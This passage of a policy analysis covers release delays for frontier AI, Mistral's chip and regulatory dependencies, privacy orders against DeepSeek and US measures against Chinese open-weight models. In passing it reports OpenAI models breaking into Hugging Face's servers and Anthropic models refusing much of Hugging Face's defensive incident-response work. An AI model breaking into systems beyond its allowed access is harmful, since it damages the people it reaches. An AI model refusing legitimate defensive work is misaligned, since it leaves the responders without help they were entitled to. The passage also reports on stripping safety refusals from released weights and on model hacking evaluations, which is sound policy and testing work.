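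Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the French-American company behind the main website for sharing open models. He wrote that it was time to accelerate, but he also endorsed Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. These positions are compatible because evaluators can look for dangerous behaviour without any say in the release date.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

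If every company slows down by the same amount, the leaders stay ahead and European customers keep depending on American models. The leaders also know the most about their own systems, which gives them an advantage in any debate over what counts as dangerous. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called Amodei's September proposals "regulatory capture" because a few large companies would define the danger, choose the inspectors and get an exemption from competition law. Compliance can add to the leaders' advantage, since a safety test may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

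However, the size of a risk does not depend on who points it out. A company's commercial motives are a good reason to check its claims, but by September there was evidence that did not depend on anyone's motives, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. The accusation of self-interest is more persuasive against specific remedies, especially the antitrust exemption, than against the claim that the danger is real.

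Regulators can also exempt companies that are behind by applying a rule only above a capability threshold. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice had a similar idea. They assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under a slowdown with such a threshold, Mistral could continue at full speed while the leaders waited, which would give it a better chance of catching up.

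Brooks objects to what happens when a challenger nears the frontier and loses its exemption. But losing the exemption need not favour the leaders. Suppose every developer has to wait 30 days before releasing a model above a fixed level of capability. A company six months behind would reach that level six months later, wait the same 30 days and still be six months behind.

The objection is more convincing for open-weight developers. If regulators require reliable filters against misuse, a company that runs its model as an online service can eventually build them, but one that publishes the weights may never be able to comply, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Such a rule would threaten Mistral's business model as well as its timetable.

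Open models can also help defenders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that after the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. The incident is a good argument for having capable open models, but defenders would still benefit from them if they were tested for a month before release.

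### How far behind Mistral is

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. Mistral calls the final version the best open-weight model for coding. It reports a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same test.

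Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, also described Large 4 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. The company's own announcement does not fully support that, since it scores Large 4 at 51% on an index of finding and fixing software flaws, below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

Mistral trails the American leaders by a wide margin in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a results page from a firm that tests AI models, gives Large 4 a score of 26 on an index that combines nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when the firm introduced this version of the index in late October, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary written by AI agents. The gap is large, though the scores do not mean that Large 4 is less than half as capable as Opus 5.5.

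The preview had scored 38 on the previous version of the index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that this made it the best model from outside the US and China, though behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The preview dropped to 25 on the new version, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Eleven other models with published or promised weights lost a similar number of points, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost none. This may be because the open models had been doing better on public tests than on unfamiliar work.

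Mensch told French radio on 8 October that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported. That looks optimistic, but Mistral is improving quickly. Its earlier Medium 3.5 model scores only 5 on the index where Large 4 scores 26.

With a gap this large, Mistral does little to undermine a 30-day review of the most capable American models. Large 4 raises a separate concern because nobody can withdraw its weights. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared, but this holds only for unmodified copies.

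### What Mistral needs from the United States

Mistral depends on the United States mainly for chips. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Stock told Nolan that the computing cluster is in France and draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral states that it also trained the previous generation, Mistral 3, on Nvidia chips.

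The company's expansion will deepen this dependence. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 more Nvidia processors near Paris, and it has a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden, according to the technology consultancy IntuitionLabs. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, according to Constantin's *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026). Owning the buildings protects Mistral from a landlord or cloud company switching it off, but it still has to buy American processors to fill them.

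Ordinary sales of these chips to a French company do not appear to require a US licence. The main US controls cover China and several dozen other countries, as well as companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world but exempted France and 17 other allies. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

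The US government could still create a licence requirement for Mistral alone. BIS could send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, or put Mistral on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled US items. Buying from a manufacturer outside the US might not help, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to many items made abroad with American technology. Either step would be extraordinary against a company in an allied country. It could delay Mistral's next model by months, but Mistral could keep using the chips it has and release any model it had already trained.

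Mistral depends less on American cloud companies than it used to. Microsoft began a multi-year partnership with Mistral in February 2024 and offers Mistral's models through Azure, according to *Timeline of Mistral AI*. Amazon's cloud offers them too. If both companies dropped the models, Mistral would lose sales, but it could still train models in its own data centres and sell access directly. Mistral also distributes weights through Hugging Face, which is based in New York, but it could host the files in France instead.

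American investors, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, have stakes in Mistral, but Europeans have provided much of its recent funding. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in September 2025. A year later, Mistral announced another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. US pressure on investors could make the next round harder, but a minority shareholder cannot normally decide when a company releases a model.

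Mistral also wants American customers. The US government contractor Booz Allen tested Large 4's ability to find flaws in source code and praised the model in Mistral's announcement. The US government could forbid its contractors to use the model, and Mistral would lose some business. Mistral also has an office in Palo Alto, so US authorities can reach some of its staff and property, but its management and main computers are in Europe.

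The June order against Anthropic gave Mistral a selling point. Stock says business continuity is the top request from customers in regulated industries, who worry that someone could cut off their access to closed models. He argues that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". That is true of models customers have already downloaded, but their access to better ones will depend partly on whether Mistral can keep buying American chips.

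### Whether Paris or Brussels could delay a release

EU law binds Mistral directly, and regulators can reach the company's managers, records and bank accounts in Paris. None of the obstacles to enforcement against a lab in Hangzhou apply to Mistral.

Mistral's duties under the AI Act depend partly on how much computation went into training Large 4. Mistral lists its predecessor, Large 3, as a general-purpose AI model without a systemic-risk label. Large 4 uses about 49 billion parameters for each token, according to Maier. By the same estimate that put DeepSeek's V3 at a third of the threshold of 10^25 operations, Large 4 would cross it after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Developers of other large models have reported using both more and fewer tokens than that. Mistral's cluster could probably do 10^25 operations in about a month, assuming each processor sustains around 10^15 useful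 operations per second, so Large 4 may well be above the threshold.

If it is, Mistral had the full list of duties, which could delay a release if the company left the work late. But neither Mistral nor a foreign provider needs the Commission's approval to release a model.

The fines are also modest for a company with so much capital. If Mistral's annual turnover were €1 billion, the maximum fine would be €30 million, or 1% of what it raised in September. Its customers are a more likely reason for it to comply, because it sells to banks and governments, which would not want a supplier in open conflict with the Commission.

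French authorities have less power over models than their closeness to Mistral might suggest. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive responsibility for supervising providers of general-purpose AI. France's national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, can test models but is not a regulator. The French data protection authority can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, which might delay a model in some cases, but this power does not address hacking ability or loss of control.

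Export control is a less obvious possibility. The EU regulates exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Article 9 of that regulation lets a member state require authorisation for exports that are not on the common EU list if public security is at stake. France used this power in February 2024 for quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, and it could try to use it for the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. The regulation covers software and electronic transfers, so a licence requirement could in effect stop Mistral from posting the weights publicly online. Applying the regulation to model weights would be legally untested, and Mistral could still supply customers inside the EU.

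The French government has not publicly indicated that it wants to use such powers. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in pushing for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly to protect companies like Mistral. The French state also has a financial stake in Mistral through its investment bank, Bpifrance. Lescure's comments in September were consistent with this history.

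The Commission's position is more mixed. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that the AI Act would let the EU help shape global efforts on AI risk. She has also argued that Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. Mensch attacked this idea in an October essay, "Build or surrender", and later warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it left frontier models to others. But von der Leyen's view is about where Europe should invest, and Brussels has not publicly asked Mistral to hold back a model.

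If officials wanted time for testing, they could start by asking Mistral for it. Mistral announced in advance that it would release Large 4 as a preview first and planned to publish the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, 2026). The gap lasted 23 days. It was not a voluntary release deferral, since customers could already use the preview while Mistral continued training. But Mistral had cybersecurity companies evaluate the model during those weeks, and the AI Office or INESIA could ask to take part next time, before the weights are public and can no longer be recalled.

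## DeepSeek's app, data protection orders and app stores

Unlike Mistral, DeepSeek has no office in the EU, but European authorities took action against it under data protection law within days of its first international success. That law applied long before the AI Act's duties for models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, and its free chatbot app soon topped the download chart in Apple's US App Store. The app stored what people typed on servers in China.

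### How the law reaches an app run from abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU and handle their personal data in doing so. Such a company has to explain what it does with the data, have a legal ground for each use, keep the data secure and appoint a representative in the EU. National data protection authorities can order it to stop using people's data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

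A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the data protection authority in that country. DeepSeek had no European headquarters, so each national authority could act separately. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists a dozen EU countries besides Italy where the app led to inquiries, complaints or official warnings.

A European authority cannot enforce an order in China, so it may turn to the companies that distribute the app, especially Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. How much this helps depends on whether the law lets the authority order the stores to act or only ask them to.

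### Italy's order of January 2025

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected, on what legal ground, and whether it kept the data in China. The next day the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told the news agency ANSA (2025) that he did not know if this "was down to us or not".

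DeepSeek replied the same day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, reports the company as saying that it had itself removed the app, that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

This argument was weak, but it had some basis in the GDPR's preamble, under which a website being accessible to Europeans does not by itself prove that its owner is offering them a service. However, Italian app stores had carried the app until that week, and when the Garante checked on 30 January, people who had already registered could still use the chatbot through the website. The authority concluded that DeepSeek was unquestionably offering its service in Italy.

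The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that the privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a clear legal ground for each use of data. It also objected that DeepSeek stored data in China, had no EU representative and had not answered its main questions. Disobeying the order could lead to fines and a criminal penalty. However, the Garante addressed the order only to DeepSeek and did not tell internet providers to block the website.

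The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj. The Garante also opened a full investigation in January 2025, but no result is public.

DeepSeek at first acted as if European law did not apply to it, but that soon changed. In February 2025 it published a privacy supplement for European users. On 21 May the Greek data protection authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, and within a week it named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Italy's consumer protection authority opened a case in June 2025 over poor warnings that the chatbot can make things up, and closed it around the turn of the year in return for binding commitments from DeepSeek. These concessions required little of DeepSeek, and it continued to store data in China.

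### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, the data protection commissioner of the state of Berlin, tried to use the app stores to enforce EU rules on data transfers. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending data to China, stop sending it, or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did not comply.

On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) notified the Irish subsidiaries of Apple and Google, under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, that DeepSeek's app was illegal content. The commissioner, Kamp, argued that the GDPR allows a company to send personal data abroad only if the data stays as well protected as in the EU, and that DeepSeek had not shown this for China, where the authorities have extensive access to companies' data.

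Anyone can send an Article 16 notice. The platform has to consider it carefully and decide, but it can refuse. A platform that leaves illegal content online after a notice can become liable for it, but only where a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That condition fits an obvious fake or a stolen photograph much better than a dispute about data transfers to China.

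Apple and Google both refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's 2025 annual report (*Jahresbericht 2025*). She planned to challenge the refusals through the companies' own complaint procedures and might then go to an out-of-court settlement body, which cannot impose a binding solution. Christakis and Raj found that the app was still in both companies' German app stores in January 2026.

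Lawyers disagree about whether Berlin chose the right legal ground. Christakis and Raj argue that the GDPR's transfer rules don't apply, because under European guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from its users is not making a "transfer". They think the Garante was more precise when it relied on the duty to keep data secure. But under the same guidelines, it is a transfer when such a company passes the data on to a separate processor outside the EU, and Berlin complained in its notice about Chinese processors. Berlin's case therefore seems stronger than Christakis and Raj suggest, though no court has tested it.

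Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* also warns that such notices turn Apple and Google into judges of complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country and remain fine in another. This criticism is fair, and the refusals show that the method is also weak in practice, so a regulator that wants a reliable result needs a binding order.

In January 2025 Apple and Google removed TikTok from their US stores when a law took effect that threatened them with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. They restored it in February, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. The law's definition centres on apps that let users see each other's posts, so it probably would not cover an ordinary chatbot, but a legislature could write a similar law for chatbots.

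### South Korea's suspension and the app's return

Much like the Garante, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began by emailing DeepSeek a list of questions, on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the app's Korean launch. It soon found that the app was sending data to companies linked to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. The commission then recommended a suspension, DeepSeek agreed, and on 15 February the app disappeared from the Korean versions of both stores.

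The suspension applied only to new downloads. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reported that people who already had the app could keep using it and that anyone could still use the website. The commission advised these users not to enter personal information.

DeepSeek made most of the changes while downloads were suspended. On 17 March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training. Later that month it supplied a privacy policy in Korean, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance affiliate. It also introduced age checks, because its rules barred children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from registering. DeepSeek removed a passage in the original policy about collecting users' "keystroke patterns", which it told investigators it had never done.

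The commission published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent device, network and app information, along with the text of prompts, to four or five companies in China and the US without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Under Korean law, these recommendations have the force of an order once the company accepts them. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had ten days to accept. It then had 60 days to report on its progress, with further inspections to follow.

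Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial. The entry *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker marks the case as concluded in November 2025.

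### Why the Korean regulator got more

| | Italy | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority did | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing data of people in Italy | Notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content | Recommended suspending downloads, then a list of changes |
| DeepSeek's first response | Denied that EU law applied and withdrew the app | Did not comply | Agreed to the suspension |
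| Latest known position | Ban in force in January 2026 | App in both stores in January 2026 | App back in both stores since 28 April 2025 |

None of the three authorities is known to have fined DeepSeek, and no later change to these positions appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Korean users gained the most. They got the training opt-out, the age checks and the deletion of prompts already sent to Volcano. According to Christakis and Raj, DeepSeek's December 2025 policy still did not give Europeans an equally clear way to refuse to have their prompts used for training. They attribute the difference to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement, its follow-up inspections and DeepSeek's interest in the Korean market.

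The regulators' demands also mattered. South Korea asked for a legal basis for sending data abroad but did not require the data to stay out of China, so DeepSeek could comply by changing its software and documents. Berlin's data protection authority wanted proof that data in China was as safe as in the EU. DeepSeek cannot control what Chinese law lets the authorities see, so cooperation alone might not have satisfied the Berlin regulator.

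DeepSeek could have fixed most of the faults found by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and it later fixed several, but the ban remained. When the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made changes within weeks and the ban ended, though the authority later fined the company €15 million, which OpenAI contested. OpenAI wanted European customers, but the Garante had little leverage over DeepSeek, which had said it had no plans for Italy.

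### Bans on government devices

Governments can keep DeepSeek's app off their own equipment without the company's cooperation or a finding that it broke the law. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on 24 January 2025. The Pentagon began blocking the service on its network four days later, after some staff had used it for about two days. NASA and the House of Representatives followed within the week. By the end of February, states including Texas, New York and Virginia had issued their own bans.

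Australia, Taiwan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic also barred the app from government systems or devices, as Christakis and Raj document. Several South Korean ministries blocked it under restrictions separate from the privacy case. Denmark's parliament banned the app from devices it issues. Companies including Toyota, Samsung and Telstra restricted its use at work.

These bans mostly address espionage and leaks, and they work because the employer controls the device. Most cover the app and website, but a few go further. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following US Department of Energy requirements, also prohibited DeepSeek's downloadable weights on equipment the department owns. A bill to remove DeepSeek from all federal agencies' systems had not passed by January 2026.

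It is hard to tell how much the bans and privacy orders reduced use of DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that found high usage in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and low usage in the West. They credit Western regulators with part of this difference. But the app remained available to the public in Germany and the United States, where people could also choose from several better-known chatbots, so the regulators may have contributed little. Worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release.

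### Apple's removal of Talkie

In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, an app made by another Chinese AI developer, MiniMax of Shanghai, from its App Store worldwide. Talkie lets people chat with AI characters, often romantically. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) cites an estimate of 11 million monthly users in October. The removal did not affect MiniMax's other products or its models.

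Journalists prompted the removal of MiniMax's Talkie from Apple's App Store. ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the app's characters held inappropriate conversations with children, and presented their findings to Apple. Apple then removed the app for sexualised content, according to Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*. Reuters' *Sexualised messages to minors* (2026) also links the removal to media reports. No regulator is known to have requested it, and the stated reason did not concern data transfers, national security or the capability of MiniMax's models.

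The date of the removal is less certain. Faisal cites a tracking service that recorded Talkie disappearing on 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores where it was sold, but Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) dates the removal to 26 November. MiniMax did not answer Caixin's request for comment.

Apple refused to block DeepSeek in a single country when a public authority asked, but it later removed Talkie everywhere after receiving evidence from reporters. This is probably because sexual messages to children plainly breach Apple's own rules, while the DeepSeek notice required Apple to judge a disputed point of European law. Apple has tight control over its store, but regulators can't count on it to use that control for purposes it does not share.

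The removal could be costly for MiniMax. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of the company's income in 2024, although MiniMax has since moved towards coding and other models for businesses. But Talkie remained on Google Play and the web, and copies already on iPhones still worked.

### Weights, other companies' copies and the next release

An order against DeepSeek's app affects the service DeepSeek runs and the data sent to it. R1's weights were public before any of the authorities acted. On 29 January 2025, the day before the Italian order, Microsoft began offering R1 through its own cloud. A company that uses R1 through Microsoft sends its prompts there rather than to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, so most of the privacy complaints against the app do not apply to that use.

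While South Korea's suspension of the DeepSeek app was in force, Ko Hak-soo, who chairs the country's data protection commission, called the use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", as long as agencies watched for security problems (Asia Business Daily, *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"*). India's technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek's models on Indian servers after security checks.

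Data protection authorities can in principle order the deletion of a model if its developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. The Korean commission has done so in another case, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, and the EU's authorities stated in a joint opinion in December 2024 that they could too. According to the Berlin commissioner's annual report, removing a person's data from a language model can require deleting or retraining the model and, once its developer has published it, every copy. DeepSeek has published R1, so nobody could delete or retrain every copy.

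The orders did not noticeably delay DeepSeek's releases either. The company published an updated V3 model on 24 March 2025, during the Korean suspension, and an updated R1 on 28 May, the day it told the Greek authority about its new representative.

Data protection authorities have delayed AI products from companies with more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish authority complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. Bard launched in the EU a month later. But Google was already offering Bard elsewhere, and the Irish authority was concerned with personal data. A regulator that wanted a month to test a model's hacking ability would need a different legal ground, and the lab would have to care about launching in Europe.

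## Kimi, Qwen and US measures against openly published Chinese models

Data protection orders did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, and the United States has done little about openly published Chinese weights either. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI of Beijing announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that K3 was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. By Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. The US government had barred all foreigners from Fable 5 five weeks before Moonshot announced that it would make K3 available to everyone.

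The framework the Trump administration finished in August did not address this problem, because it covers only closed models that companies volunteer and exempts open models once they are released. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models are "an access and procurement fight" that officials are negotiating separately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expects the exemption to give Chinese developers a "boost". American companies can use it too, but Chinese labs have the most to gain because they publish most of the best open models.

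### Why a release rule fails once weights are public

Moonshot could hold K3 back or switch it off until it published the weights. After that, anyone could copy them. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the protection against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can monitor users, filter requests and ban accounts only while it controls access to the model. The model's trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often remove them.

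Other companies can then sell access to the model. TechInformed reported that K3's licence lets third parties run it on their own computers. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the conservative Manhattan Institute, companies ranging from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks host Chinese open models, and competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. These hosts could keep offering the model even if Moonshot went out of business.

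Companies that host the models give US regulators some leverage, at least over the largest ones. Just holding K3 in memory takes about ten Nvidia H200 chips, so most people who want to use it have to go through a company that owns such equipment, and many of those companies are American.

Alibaba, by contrast, has published many Qwen models small enough to run on a laptop, without a hosting company and out of regulators' sight. American businesses use Qwen too. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on it for customer service. But Alibaba keeps some of its most capable models closed, such as Qwen3-Max from 2025, and sells access to them online. Since Alibaba has shares on the New York Stock Exchange and data centres in the United States, American officials could put real pressure on it over a closed model, but they have no comparable leverage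 over Moonshot.

### Testing without the lab's consent

One advantage of open weights for regulators is that a government can test the model without asking the developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the center's own cloud servers. Their report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July, three weeks after the release.

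CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, with overall ability similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It trailed US models by more in hacking and on unfamiliar software tasks than in mathematics and science. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. But on a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%.

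GLM-5.2 usually refused requests with an openly malicious purpose. When CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench without such a purpose, it refused none.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot's announcement. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

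The agencies also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. These results suggest that K3 can attack small, badly protected businesses once someone gives it a way in. They do not show that it could break into a well-defended bank, because the test network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it.

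The agencies' report came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights. The agencies could test the model early because Moonshot had already opened it as an online service. But if they had found something alarming, neither the US nor the UK government would have had a legal way to make Moonshot withhold the weights.

Three weeks later Z.ai, an outside lab, voluntarily deferred a release without an order from any regulator. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would delay the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, and then Z.ai published the weights. The delay was about half the maximum American review, and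 OpenAI and Anthropic go further by making organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Still, it is a better precedent for delaying a Chinese release than anything Western governments have achieved by compulsion.

CAISI's ability to keep testing is less certain than its technical reports suggest. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had no permanent head, after officials removed Collin Burns four days into the job. He also objected that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

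### The Entity List and financial sanctions

The US government has considered several measures that would go further than testing. The most familiar is the Entity List, which restricts what people may supply to a listed company. BIS usually refuses licences to do so, but the list doesn't restrict downloading the company's weights, so Americans could still legally run Kimi if BIS listed Moonshot.

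Being on the Entity List did not stop Z.ai from training or publishing strong models, though the company might have done even better with unrestricted access to American chips. BIS added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying the company's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. A year later, the company sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. According to CAISI, its market value rose from $7 billion at the time of the sale to $65 billion in mid-July 2026, and its revenue doubled every year from 2022 to reach $105 million in 2025. It then released what US government testers considered the best open-weight model in the world, which they downloaded from an American website.

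BIS has also listed Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, which make AI models among other things. There is no public sign that it has listed Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Rumours of new listings grew over the summer, after American companies and officials accused Chinese labs of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that BIS had not listed any lab in response by mid-October.

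Treasury sanctions would reach further, because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company and freeze its property in the US. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to use them against Chinese labs that had stolen American technology. A bill from Congressman Bill Huizenga would have the government identify the companies responsible and consider both adding them to the Entity List and sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency powers law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

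That 1977 law does not let the president regulate or prohibit trade in "information or informational materials", an exception that could matter a great deal for open weights. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok from app stores. A company that hosts Kimi could argue that published weights are information too. The government would probably answer that weights are working software, and no court has decided the question. Either way, sanctions could stop an American host from paying Moonshot for a licence, but they might not stop it from using files that Moonshot gives away.

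### Rules for American hosts

A supply-chain rule could apply directly to the companies that make Chinese models available in the US. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China, if the transactions pose an undue risk. In June 2024 the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers within a month and stop sending updates by the end of September. Existing users could keep using the software.

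A similar rule for AI models could bar American cloud companies from offering Kimi or Qwen and American websites from distributing the weights. It would reduce American use of Chinese models more than any other measure under discussion. But the 2019 order also relies on the 1977 law, so a host could raise the same exception for information. The rule also would not bind a host in Singapore or remove copies people have already downloaded.

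Axios reported that the Commerce Department had considered using both supply-chain restrictions and the Entity List. The department has published no such rule for Chinese models, possibly in part because of trade diplomacy. Reuters reported that in February 2026 the administration halted several other technology measures against China, including restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Officials can presumably revive a halted draft quickly, but a Chinese lab has little reason to change its plans for a rule that depends on trade talks.

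In 2025 the administration also considered an executive order on liability, but the president did not sign it. The order would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted responsibility for any breach. No host can honestly give that guarantee, because nobody can reliably prove that a large model has no hidden flaws. Cautious companies would probably have dropped Chinese models, while smaller ones with little to lose might have taken the risk. The president would also have needed legal authority to impose these conditions, probably from the same 1977 law.

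The mildest option was for the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office to issue an official warning against Chinese models. The warning would have had no legal force, but banks, insurers and government contractors tend to take such warnings seriously. Neither office appears to have issued one.

### Procurement bans and "derivative models"

Congress has focused on the AI that the government itself buys and uses. In June 2025, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have required a public list of AI models from hostile countries and kept them out of federal agencies, as The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) reported. The bill did not pass, but the defence law for 2026 included a narrower ban that made the Pentagon remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

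The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would widen that ban. The Senate's armed services committee sent it to the full chamber on 15 June 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1651 would require the Pentagon to ban buying, deploying or using models from a long list of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. According to Zhou, the section also covers "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. Developers can make one by training the original further, compressing it, merging it with another model or distilling it.

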